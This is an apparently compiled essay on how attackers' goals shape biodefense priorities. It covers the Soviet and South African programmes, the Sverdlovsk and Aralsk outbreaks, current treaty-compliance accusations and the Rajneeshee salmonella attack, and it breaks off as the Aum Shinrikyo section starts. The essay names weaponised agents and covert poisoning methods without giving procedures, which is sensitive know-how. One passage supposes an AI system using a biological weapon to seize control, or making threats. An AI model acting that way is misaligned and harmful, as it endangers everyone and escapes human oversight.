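# How attackers' goals change biodefense priorities: coercion, mass casualties and human extinction

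## What attackers want and what defenders can protect

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a poison produced by a living thing, used deliberately to harm people, animals or crops. Biodefense means preventing such attacks and limiting the damage when prevention fails. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, has banned these weapons since 1975, but some member states secretly continued their programmes. In their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a study of the 44 countries suspected since 1915 of pursuing biological weapons. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 never had one.

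Terrorists have seldom used disease. *Going Viral*, a 2022 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, counts 38 attacks involving biological weapons among the more than 200,000 in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on interviews with laboratory veterans, finds only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

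Because there have been so few biological attacks, defenders have to plan for kinds that nobody has yet tried, and they cannot prepare equally for all of them. The right preparations depend largely on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a concession from a government poses a different problem from one who wants to kill everyone, and masks or shelters that help against one may do little against the other.

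### Three goals, and disablement

Coercion means getting a target to act or yield by threatening harm or inflicting a limited amount of it. The target must survive and be able to concede, so a coercer needs some of the harm to remain avoidable. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, describes a wartime form in which a state attacks civilians so that their suffering pushes their government to give in. Part of the pressure comes from dread of disease, and even a small attack can have a large psychological effect. In *Going Viral*'s interpretation, whoever posted the anthrax letters was relying at least partly on that dread.

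A mass-casualty attack is meant to kill as many people as possible, without a plan to kill everyone, while an extinction attempt is meant to leave no survivors. An enormous death toll can still fall far short of extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis calculates that a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 78 million people, far more than the estimated population of the prehistoric world. RISE, a green anarchist group in 1970s Chicago, sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists. Because its members intended some people to survive, they were planning a mass-casualty attack rather than an extinction attempt.

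RISE also shows why a fourth term, disablement, is useful. It means ending humanity's ability to resist or to run its industry, whether or not everyone dies. Disablement can be the whole aim of an attacker who wants power, or a first step for one who wants extinction, since survivors without factories or medicine are easier to kill.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a related distinction in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*. Some catastrophes might kill everyone directly. Others might lead to extinction indirectly, or do comparable damage. For example, a virus might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild an industrial civilisation, or an AI system might use a biological weapon while trying to seize control. He thinks most of the danger comes from the indirect kind, and over the years he has grown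 more doubtful that disease alone could kill everybody. This is one specialist's judgement, and he has little confidence in it, but if it is roughly right, attacks that would disable a society deserve more of defenders' attention than attacks that would kill everyone outright.

### Goal, type of attacker and capability

The type of attacker is only a rough guide to its goal. States tend to want security and advantage, while doomsday sects want the end of the world. Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, base a strategy on roughly this division. They would dissuade states by increasing the drawbacks of a weapons programme, and they would keep materials and expertise away from apocalyptic groups, which they do not expect to dissuade.

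This works as a first approximation, but it has important exceptions. The Rajneeshees, a religious community in Oregon, poisoned people in 1984 merely to keep them from voting in a local election. The Soviet Union, a state with plenty to lose, worked on genetically engineered smallpox, which could easily have spread back to its own population. Snyder-Beattie puts AI systems in a separate category, and his worries include both AI takeover and AI systems that bargain or make threats. A state, a sect or an AI may have any of these goals. Some attackers fit none of them well. Personal grudges or delusions motivated roughly 17 per cent of the incidents in the database that *Going Viral* draws on.

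Capability is separate from intent, and a group may want to kill everyone but be unable to culture any pathogen. *Going Viral* ties intent mainly to ideology and capability mainly to organisation. Its scale of organisation runs from lone individuals through small cells and formal groups to state-backed groups, with rogue scientists as a special case because they have great expertise but little support. Lewis expects the danger to come first from the few most sophisticated actors and to shift towards the more numerous, less sophisticated ones as technical barriers fall.

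Specialists disagree about why biological attacks have been so rare, and the reason affects how much falling barriers matter. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, Snyder-Beattie attributes bioterrorism's poor record mostly to the limits of technology, and he believes that many people would cause a catastrophe if they could. Olvera agrees that biological weapons are hard to make, but adds that a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable for almost any practical purpose. She argues that easier biology would not tempt many new attackers, because AI makes the alternatives easier too.

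The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since they mostly concern different goals. Olvera's argument is strong for attackers who want something from the world, but much weaker for the few who want to destroy it. She also allows that new technology or new kinds of attacker could change the calculation. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes a related complaint from Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They hold that AI companies concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus and pay too little attention to states and organised groups.

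### How the goal narrows the choice of weapon

For a defender, the most important property of a biological agent is whether it is contagious. A contagious agent, such as smallpox, spreads to people who were not exposed to the release, while a non-contagious agent harms only those who were. Anthrax is the standard example of a non-contagious agent because it hardly spreads between people.

A coercer wants to control when the harm occurs, who suffers it and who is blamed. The harm has to come at the threatened time, fall on people whose suffering puts pressure on the target, and stop if the target gives in. Contagious disease does not reliably meet any of these conditions. The attacker does not control when or where it spreads, as Olvera notes, and vaccinating the attacker's own side beforehand reveals the plan.

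Non-contagious agents are easier to control, but they too are awkward to use as threats. Biological weapons depend heavily on surprise, and Koblentz, citing the political scientist Robert Pape, argues that a strategy that needs surprise has no coercive value because the attacker cannot reveal it to make a threat. A government with accurate warning can organise medical and public-health measures that reduce the harm from an attack. Yassif, Korol and Kane list deniable economic attack among the reasons a state might want such weapons, but staying anonymous also makes coercion difficult, because the target needs to know who is making the demand.

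Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, also writing in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, apply the point about control to pathogens that are both extremely lethal and extremely transmissible. A state that released one would probably infect its own citizens and leaders. Its rivals know this, so they would not believe a threat to use it, and the weapon would be useless for blackmail as well as war.

A state might vaccinate its people before attacking, but Curran and Eyal answer that even a vaccine that protected 97 per cent of them would leave 3 per cent dead, a loss that only a state facing annihilation might accept. They concede that a much better vaccine would weaken their case, so very good protection could make an attack more tempting. Their argument also assumes that governments reason this way, and the Soviet work on smallpox suggests that at least one was not deterred by such reasoning.

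An attacker who wants mass casualties cares more about reach than about precision or timing, so much of what makes contagious agents unattractive to a coercer matters less. Precision and timing still matter to attackers with supporters to protect. A nationalist movement that started an epidemic, for example, would have to expect deaths among its own people. *Going Viral* concludes that COVID-19 probably put such groups off biological weapons but made the weapons more interesting to apocalyptic cults and others who want drastic change everywhere. Koblentz adds that some extremist groups may even welcome severe retaliation as part of the final battle they hope to provoke.

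An extinction attempt must also reach people who are isolated, on remote islands or behind closed doors. People can survive a disease that spreads only between people by keeping away from others. That doesn't protect them if the disease also spreads from the environment, for instance because the organism persists in soil or dust. Anyone who goes outdoors then needs a barrier between the outside air and their lungs. Snyder-Beattie therefore thinks that outright extinction might require a good deal of spread from the environment. He gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might spread this way. He also thinks that attacks relying on spread between people, which isolation can defeat, are probably much easier to carry out and therefore more likely.

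*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, covers both routes with three test cases. In the fast scenario, a lethal disease spreads rapidly from person to person, and the paper proposes respirators and air cleaning for vital workers. In the silent scenario, the disease infects much of the population before anyone shows symptoms, so early detection is needed as well. In the saturating scenario, the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, which calls for sealed suits and shelters with filtered air. The paper assumes a near-worst-case pathogen and a near-best-case public response, so it tests whether the equipment could work rather than predicting how people would behave.

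Intent seems to matter more as the scale of the disaster grows. Lewis reports a 2008 survey in which the median respondent gave a natural pandemic a 60 per cent chance of killing at least a million people before 2100, and an engineered one 30 per cent. For human extinction the order reversed, with 0.05 per cent for natural disease and 2 per cent for engineered. The respondents had no training in calibrating such estimates and disagreed widely, so the figures deserve little trust. The reversal is more believable, since natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce, and killing the last survivors would not help them do so.

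### Four protections

The broadest protection covers the general population, and it prevents deaths now. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for defences that should work against any pathogen, combines protective equipment, buildings with built-in barriers and sterilisation, early-warning systems and rapid medical countermeasures. The first two rely on a fact that Snyder-Beattie stresses, that any pathogen has to enter the human body and has few ways in. He regards the airways as the hardest to guard, which is why so much of the discussion is about masks and clean air.

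A narrower aim is to protect vital workers, the people without whom power, water, food, health care and public order fail. If those services collapsed, many people whom the disease had spared would die. This could happen even if no workers died. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns that the effect on labour-intensive industries could be catastrophic if enough workers stayed at home for fear of infection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* estimates that the United States has about 50 million vital workers. The national stockpile held some 540 million disposable masks in 2022, barely enough to supply them for ten days.

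Continuity of industry means keeping essential production and its supply chains working through the catastrophe. This requires healthy workers, but they are not enough, because a fully staffed water plant still stops when it runs out of chemicals. Keeping industry running preserves the ability to recover, along with defences that only an industrial society can mount. Snyder-Beattie cites a report by his colleague Adin Richards on attacks against agriculture. According to the report, existing methods could turn natural gas into enough food to keep hundreds of millions of people alive if every crop vanished. This would work only while people could still extract the gas and run the plants.

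A refuge is a place prepared so that a group can survive there and later rebuild. It saves very few people but is meant to prevent extinction. Isolation and good supplies might be enough against a disease that spreads between people. If the disease persists in the environment, the refuge would also need filtered air, like the shelters in RAND's saturating scenario.

These protections overlap, since a respirator on a power engineer protects a person, a service and an industry at once. But a measure can also do a great deal for one goal and almost nothing for another. Lewis cites a worst-case model of antimicrobial resistance, the growing failure of drugs such as antibiotics, in which 100 million people die over 35 years. Preventing all those deaths would be a great medical achievement, but it would barely change the chance of human extinction, because humanity lived through most of its history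 without antibiotics. A refuge for a thousand people, by contrast, would save at most its own occupants, about one person in eight million, in a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world. If an attack killed everyone outside, humanity's survival would depend on those thousand people.

How defenders should weigh recovery against bare survival depends on whether the survivors of a collapse would rebuild, which nobody can settle by experiment. Lewis sees grounds for optimism because many people would remain even after a 99 per cent loss, they would inherit existing knowledge, and the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If he is right to be hopeful, extinction is the loss to fear most, and refuges become more important. But he also lists reasons for doubt: civilisation may have been a lucky accident, one catastrophe may lead to another, and a later society might handle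 dangers worse than the present one. Each of these doubts strengthens the case for keeping industry running to prevent a collapse.

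## State programmes: the Soviet Union and South Africa

During the 1980s the Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret biological weapons programmes, although both had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet planners were preparing for a world war and intended to use some of their weapons against whole cities. The South African officers behind Project Coast mostly wanted ways to kill individual opponents of apartheid without leaving evidence of murder. Protections against one programme would have done little against the other. The Soviet programme also had accidents, which pose separate problems for biodefense.

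### What the Soviet Union built, and why

The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest known to historians. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie says it employed tens of thousands of scientists in the 1970s and 1980s and cost perhaps as much as 1 per cent of the Soviet defence budget. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, puts the total staff at about 60,000 in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). Both workforce estimates are rough, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

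Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian organisation. Snyder-Beattie describes concentric circles of secrecy. At one large plague research institute, most researchers believed they were helping to prevent the disease, while a small inner group used their results to work out how to weaponise it. An outsider who interviewed the staff would mostly have met people who thought they worked in public health, which is one reason such programmes are hard to find.

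Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that Soviet military and political leaders intended to use these weapons in a large war with the United States, possibly to answer or deter a nuclear attack. According to Alibek, planners distinguished operational weapons, for targets behind the enemy's front lines, from strategic weapons, for distant targets such as American cities. The strategic weapons were for mass-casualty attacks, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone in Moscow wanted human extinction. The plans for using the weapons are less certain than the size of the programme, because most of the evidence about intended use comes from former insiders and the military archives that could confirm it remain closed.

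State programmes have generally preferred agents that hardly spread between people, because users can keep some control over who gets hurt. The US stockpile held only agents of this kind when President Nixon ended the country's offensive programme in 1969. China's former programme was more mixed. According to the US State Department (2025), it reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, tularemia, cholera and plague. Of these, only cholera and plague readily cause further infections. Soviet planners also relied heavily on non-contagious agents, especially anthrax.

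Smallpox, which spreads through the air from person to person, was the main exception. Moulange thinks the Soviet programme very likely produced it in very large quantities. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating against it. Each year more people in both the Soviet Union and the United States lacked immunity, which made the weapon more powerful but also more dangerous to its owner. Alibek classes smallpox as a strategic weapon, which means that planners would have released it on another continent. The distance might have delayed the disease's spread back to the Soviet Union but would not have prevented it.

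### The blowback argument and two replies

According to the blowback argument, contagious weapons are useless to a state because they would also harm its own side. Curran and Eyal make this argument about the most dangerous pathogens. Nixon made a similar point in 1969, when he said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

Biological weapons have harmed the side that used them. Sheldon Harris's *Factories of Death* (1994) describes how the Japanese army spread plague, cholera and other diseases in China during the Second World War. In 1942 thousands of Japanese soldiers fell ill after advancing into areas their own side had contaminated. The episode also weakens the conclusion that states will avoid such weapons because of this risk, since the Japanese army did use them. Its commanders may have expected the harm to stay among the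 Chinese.

Snyder-Beattie considers the blowback argument strong but offers two replies. One is that a contagious weapon could serve as a second-strike weapon, which a country holds back to retaliate after an enemy attack. He believes the Soviet Union thought of its weapons in roughly this way, as one layer in a larger defence. A government whose cities had already been destroyed in a nuclear war would have much less to lose from an epidemic. Curran and Eyal's exception for a state facing annihilation covers nearly the same case.

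This reply is a better explanation of why a state might use the weapon than of how the weapon would prevent a war. The threat of retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet Union denied having a programme. Koblentz's objection to coercion with biological weapons applies here too. Soviet leaders may have hoped that American intelligence would suspect enough to make the United States cautious. Without such suspicion, Soviet smallpox could hardly have deterred an American nuclear attack, though it could have been used to retaliate for one.

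The other reply is that weapons programmes do not always follow strategy. Snyder-Beattie points out that the Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox, whether or not this was rational. He attributes this partly to the institutes' desire for biology funding and to a culture in which scientists tried to devise the nastiest weapons they could, with little regard for whether anyone had a use for them. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, recalled a rumour that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to close Biopreparat but heard that he would face a coup if he tried. Snyder-Beattie could not confirm it.

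If programmes outgrow their strategic purpose, as the bureaucratic explanation holds, a weapon's uselessness is poor evidence that nobody is making it. Deterrence by denial, the attempt to discourage attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, also has limits, because an institute whose budget depends on smallpox weapons might keep developing them after good defences had persuaded generals that they were pointless. A pathogen developed this way can escape from the laboratory even if no leader ever intends to use it.

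### Two Soviet accidents

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The main scholarly account is *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who visited the city after the Soviet collapse, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the facility to the southern edge of the city, about four kilometres away, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April, which was evidence that the spores had spread through the air rather than in contaminated meat.

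A report from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, also puts the number of deaths at 66. Alibek heard from a colleague that the true number was 105. Some undercounting is plausible because so many records are missing, but only the figure of 66 comes with a list of cases.

Sverdlovsk is also the best available evidence of what a deliberate anthrax attack on a city might look like. The disease did not spread beyond the people who had breathed the spores, so authorities could have concentrated on a small area if they had known where the cloud had gone. Some patients fell ill only weeks after the release, the last after about six weeks, so many exposed people would have had time to take antibiotics before they became sick. American health authorities applied this lesson after the anthrax letters of 2001, when they offered a 60-day course of antibiotics to about 10,000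 people who might have inhaled spores.

Medicines specific to the agent are therefore very useful against a controllable weapon, provided that they are stored nearby and somebody notices the release quickly. A government can also vaccinate the soldiers and emergency workers most likely to be targeted, and put detectors and stocks of antibiotics in the most exposed cities. It gains much less from providing masks or vaccines to people hundreds of kilometres away, who are in no danger unless the attacker strikes there too.

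The other well-known accident involved smallpox. In the summer of 1971 a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, sailed on the Aral Sea, a salt lake in Soviet Central Asia with an island where the military tested biological weapons. A young fisheries scientist fell ill on board and went home to the port of Aralsk, in Kazakhstan. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (2002), by Jonathan Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that ten people caught smallpox and three died, a young woman and two infants, none of whom had been vaccinated. Officials isolated patients and their contacts, closed off the town and vaccinated almost 50,000 residents in about two weeks.

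In Snyder-Beattie's version of this story, a smallpox test hits a fishing boat. The evidence for a weapons test is good but incomplete. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said in 2001 that a test on the island had caused the outbreak, and the infected scientist remembered staying on the ship throughout the voyage. But the Soviet investigators who secretly examined the outbreak in 1971 supposed that she had caught the disease ashore in one of the ports. They may not have known about the tests, or may not have been free to mention them.

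The number of victims in Sverdlovsk depended on how many people stood under the cloud, while in Aralsk it depended on how quickly officials acted after a single infection and how many residents already had some immunity. The seven survivors in Aralsk had all been vaccinated before the outbreak. Most people alive today have never been vaccinated against smallpox, so the same accident would now be harder to stop. Smallpox also killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer in England, after a civilian laboratory accident in 1978. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory and probably caught the virus through an air duct, according to the Hoover Institution's report. Doctors first treated her for chickenpox, and a doctor today who has never seen smallpox might well make the same mistake.

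An accident with a contagious weapon therefore calls for protecting the whole population, because nobody has chosen the victims and planners cannot identify a likely group in advance. The first patients may be laboratory staff, their families or strangers. Stocks of specific medicines help if the escaped agent is familiar, but weapons designers try to defeat medicines. Snyder-Beattie mentions Soviet strains of plague that resisted 16 kinds of antibiotic. Against such a strain, isolation, masks and clean air would matter more at first because they do not depend on knowing what has escaped.

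The Soviet government hid both outbreaks from other countries, and in Sverdlovsk its false story about meat drew attention away from airborne spread. A government that has broken a treaty has a strong reason to lie about an outbreak when its neighbours most need accurate information. Other countries therefore need ways to detect unusual outbreaks without relying on the host government's honesty.

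### Is an accident the main danger?

Snyder-Beattie estimates that accidental or unauthorised release accounts for more than 80 per cent of the catastrophic risk from state programmes, where a catastrophe is an event that kills a substantial fraction of humanity. He reasons that weapons programmes have had many accidents, while a government would be about as reluctant to order the use of a catastrophic disease as the use of nuclear weapons. He warns against taking his figures on the sources of risk too literally.

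The history supports the first half of this argument. The Soviet programme had one certain and one probable accidental release that caused deaths, and historians have not established that it ever used smallpox deliberately. But neither accident came near a global catastrophe. They show that releases happen, but they are little evidence of how often a release would go on to kill a large part of humanity.

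That second question could change the answer, because a deliberate attack would probably be more dangerous than a leak. An accident usually begins in one place, near people who may know what has escaped and may have a vaccine for it, whereas an attacker can start outbreaks in several crowded places at once. Nobody has good figures for these risks, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. If accidental releases are 40 times as common as deliberate ones, but a deliberate release is ten times as likely to become a catastrophe, accidents account for 40 parts of the risk out of 50, or 80 per cent. If accidents are only 20 times as common, their share falls to 67 per cent. If, in addition, a deliberate release is 40 times as likely to become a catastrophe, rather than ten, the share falls to a third.

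Deliberate use may be more likely than the estimate implies. Moulange reports that Jeff Alstott, an AI and biosecurity specialist formerly at RAND, told a US Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Moulange takes this as a sign that fear of infecting one's own side does not deter everyone. However, outsiders cannot examine the records, and Moulange's summary does not make clear who had the desire or what kind of weapon they had in mind.

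Snyder-Beattie thinks the best objection to his argument is that a government desperate enough to release a catastrophic disease would probably also be fighting a nuclear war. Deliberate use might be rare, but it would come when hospitals, factories and governments were already failing, whereas after a peacetime accident society could still make masks and vaccines. The threat to humanity's survival may be greatest when nuclear war and a catastrophic disease coincide.

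His category also combines accidents with deliberate releases by insiders, which need different safeguards. Better ventilation and training can prevent an accident, but they do not stop an insider from taking a pathogen out of the building. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a panel of the US National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, the deadliest bioterrorist attack in American history was an unauthorised release from a state laboratory whose work was defensive.

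In peacetime, a state's contagious weapon is probably more likely to escape by accident than to be released deliberately. The figure of 80 per cent is a guess, but a defender does not need it to be right, because protecting the whole population helps against a contagious disease whether it leaked or somebody released it. The possibility of deliberate use in a nuclear war mainly affects where supplies should be kept. Masks in a few central warehouses might be enough after an accident, but in a war they could burn or become impossible to deliver, so households and essential workplaces would need their own supplies beforehand.

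### Project Coast and covert killing

South Africa's programme was much smaller than the Soviet one and served a different purpose. The South African Defence Force set up Project Coast in 1981 and put Wouter Basson, a military doctor, in charge. Officially, the project was meant to protect South African troops from chemical weapons they might face in Angola. Most of its work was chemical, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, a front company near Pretoria, did the biological work.

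Most of what the public knows about South Africa's programme comes from two sources. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the official inquiry into apartheid-era abuses, held hearings on it in 1998, and Chandré Gould and Peter Folb wrote a detailed history, *Project Coast* (2002), for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Schalk van Rensburg, a senior scientist at Roodeplaat, testified at the hearings that the most common instruction was to find something that would kill a person, make the death look natural and escape detection in an ordinary forensic laboratory. A laboratory list from 1989 recorded deliveries of poisons and harmful bacteria, some of them hidden in food, drink or cigarettes.

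The customers for Roodeplaat's products wanted victims to die without anyone suspecting an attack. This aim fits neither coercion, which requires a demand, nor mass killing. Contagious disease would have been a poor choice for them, since a cluster of cases attracts investigation.

The best-documented poisoning from this period used a chemical. In 1989 Frank Chikane, a clergyman who led the South African Council of Churches, repeatedly became seriously ill while travelling. Doctors in the United States suspected poisoning, and it later emerged that state agents had contaminated his clothes. In 2007 the former police minister Adriaan Vlok and four former police officers pleaded guilty to attempted murder.

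Evidence that anyone used the biological products is weaker. Gould and Folb record a former covert operative's claim that his unit tried to put cholera bacteria into the water supply of a refugee camp in Namibia in 1989, and that the attempt failed because the water was chlorinated. If the story is true, an ordinary public-health measure stopped a state's biological attack.

Scientists also told the commission about research on a vaccine that would secretly make black women infertile, and about discussions of a disease that would harm only black people. Neither idea produced anything usable. The Hoover Institution's report warns that a disease targeting one ethnic group has become less fanciful as gene editing has grown more precise, and it cites a 2017 Chinese military textbook that lists "specific ethnic genetic attacks" as a possible form of offensive weapon. The textbook entry is evidence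 of interest at most, not evidence that such a weapon exists or would work.

Basson denied wrongdoing, and in 2002 the Pretoria High Court acquitted him of all the charges he still faced, which included murder and fraud. The verdict is a reason to treat individual allegations with care, especially those that depend on a single former operative. It does not refute the whole history, because the court decided only whether prosecutors had proved particular charges against one person. The purpose of the work is more certain, because several scientists described it and the delivery list supports their accounts.

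Defending against covert killing requires close protection of likely targets, doctors who consider poison when they can't explain an illness, and laboratories that can test for unusual substances. Masks for the whole country would not have helped Chikane. He was a critic of the state, and the people trying to kill him worked for it, whereas governments naturally think first of protecting their own officials and military commanders. Someone in his position needs doctors and laboratories outside that state's control, which in his case were in another country.

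In a similar recent case, European governments announced in February 2026 their finding that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier, was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South American frog. The Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote* cites the finding as proof that states still use toxins for assassination, and criticises policymakers for concentrating on contagious viruses and bacteria.

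Identifying the attacker matters more here than in an accident because secrecy is a large part of the weapon's value. A killer who expects to be named may decide that the murder is not worth the consequences. Better forensic science will therefore deter little unless other governments act on its results. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the Navalny finding should lead to an international inspection of suspected Russian chemical weapons sites. It adds that a 1991 US law may require the US government to make its own determination within 60 days and impose new sanctions. However, the Hoover Institution's report notes that Russia, North Korea and Syria have recently used banned chemical weapons against dissidents without any significant lasting penalty.

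### Current accusations and denials

The State Department reports each year on other countries' compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, it names four countries but accuses only two of currently having an offensive programme. The department defines a programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop or keep biological agents for use or potential use as weapons. A country can therefore have a programme without having finished weapons or a plan to attack.

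| Country | The State Department's finding | What the country has declared under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | It "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the convention | "Nothing new to declare" about its biodefense work |
| North Korea | It "has an offensive BW program" and is violating the convention | Nothing relevant to report in 1990, and no declaration since |
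| China | Past activities with possible weapons uses raise concerns; the department cannot tell whether China eliminated its former programme | A declaration every year since 1989, none of which admits to an offensive programme |
| Iran | It "has not abandoned its intention" to do offensive research and development | Some defensive studies; its most recent declarations, in 2016 and 2021, were incomplete |

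The department believes the Russian government absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It points to continuing renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. It says North Korea can probably deliver biological agents with sprayers and poison pens, which would suit covert attacks. The department is more cautious about China and Iran. It is concerned about Chinese military research on marine toxins, and it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep open the option of making weapons.

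These are intelligence judgements, published with little of the supporting evidence. Construction at a virology institute could serve either a weapons programme or defensive research, which the convention allows. The department's confidence presumably rests on secret information. Its record on Moscow makes its judgements more credible. In 1984 it publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, eight years before President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

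Russia rejects such findings. Its foreign ministry dismissed an earlier edition of the report as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. North Korea has also denied having biological weapons. In 2015, after a foreign researcher suggested that an institute in Pyongyang could produce anthrax, the government invited American politicians to see for themselves.

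Moscow makes its own accusations. In TASS's *Washington, Kiev implementing military-biological program in Ukraine*, Deputy Foreign Minister Dmitry Lyubinsky claims that laboratories in Ukraine developed components of biological weapons near Russia's borders. Ukraine denies this. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that in March 2022 the United Nations said it had no information about violations by Ukraine or the United States, and that in November of that year the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an inquiry. It also reports that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, released material about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. Even if that description is accurate, it does not show that the laboratories made weapons, because hospitals and veterinary services routinely study pathogens too.

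The convention has no inspectors who could settle these disputes. Lyubinsky blames the United States for blocking work since 2001 on a legally binding protocol that would have allowed monitoring, and the US government did reject the draft that year. Without inspections, true accusations are hard to tell from false ones and easy to dismiss. The Hoover Institution's report describes a scenario in which a state fakes digital evidence of an attack with a virus that nobody made, then uses that evidence to justify sanctions or military action. Investigators therefore need evidence that outsiders can check, such as samples tested independently by laboratories in several countries.

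In its public findings, the State Department does not say whether Russia or North Korea has a contagious weapon ready for use. Its remark about poison pens suggests a need for better forensic laboratories and protection for likely victims. The history of Sergiyev Posad is a reason to prepare for an escaped virus, which could happen even if no leader ever decided to attack. Neither precaution can substitute for the other.

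## Two sects with different goals: the Rajneeshees and Aum Shinrikyo

Religious sects that turn to biological weapons can have very different goals. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a commune in Oregon, wanted to make some of their neighbours too ill to vote. A few years later Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, wanted to hasten the end of the world. Yet each group followed a single guru, had medically trained members and its own laboratories, and turned to disease because of an election. A defender who treated sects as one kind of attacker would have misjudged at least one of these two.

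### Poisoned salad bars in Oregon

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a large ranch in Wasco County, a farming area of about 21,000 people, and founded a city there. Opponents challenged the city's charter in court, which kept the commune from building much more. Its members believed the election of county commissioners on 6 November 1984 would strongly affect later decisions about land. The commune's leaders brought in thousands of homeless people from across the country to vote. A small group around Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, also planned to keep other voters at home by making them ill.

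That September and October, 751 people in The Dalles, the county's main town, fell ill with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. At least 45 went to hospital, and nobody died. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) traced most cases to ten restaurants. Eight of the ten had salad bars, compared with three of the town's other 28 restaurants. Members of the commune later described the poisonings as a trial run. They never carried out the main attack, and the commune gave up on the election after officials tightened checks on new voters.

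The plan was closest to coercion, since the poisoners used limited harm to get a political result. But they made no demand, and they needed their victims to think it was ordinary food poisoning. Deaths would have worked against them by drawing more investigators. An illness that spread widely would also have been a nuisance, because the commune was in the same county. Only 11 of the 751 patients seem to have caught the disease from another patient.

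State health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They had some reason to, because about a hundred restaurant employees had fallen sick. One of them, who became ill on 10 September, early in the outbreak, was responsible for the potato salad that investigators linked most strongly to illness at their restaurant.

Other findings did not fit this explanation. Workers generally fell ill no earlier than customers. The restaurants had no water supply, food or supplier in common, and the suspect dish differed from one restaurant to the next. Two of them hosted 20 banquets during the outbreak, with food from the same kitchens, and investigators found no cases among guests who ate only at the banquets. With hindsight, this suggests that somebody contaminated the food after it reached the public salad bars. But as Török and colleagues note, investigators rarely suspect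 deliberate contamination.

James Weaver, an Oregon congressman, accused the commune of the poisonings in a speech to the House of Representatives in February 1985, but he had no proof. That September, Sheela left for Europe, and Rajneesh publicly accused her and her associates of the poisonings and other crimes. In October the FBI seized a sample from the commune's medical centre that laboratories could not distinguish from the outbreak strain. Sheela and the nurse who ran the laboratory later pleaded guilty. Health investigators had found out within weeks where people were getting sick, but establishing that it was a crime took a year and depended on a quarrel among the attackers.

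### Who Aum expected to survive

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues give the most detailed account of its weapons in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They interviewed leading members, some on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned these members closely about the biological programme.

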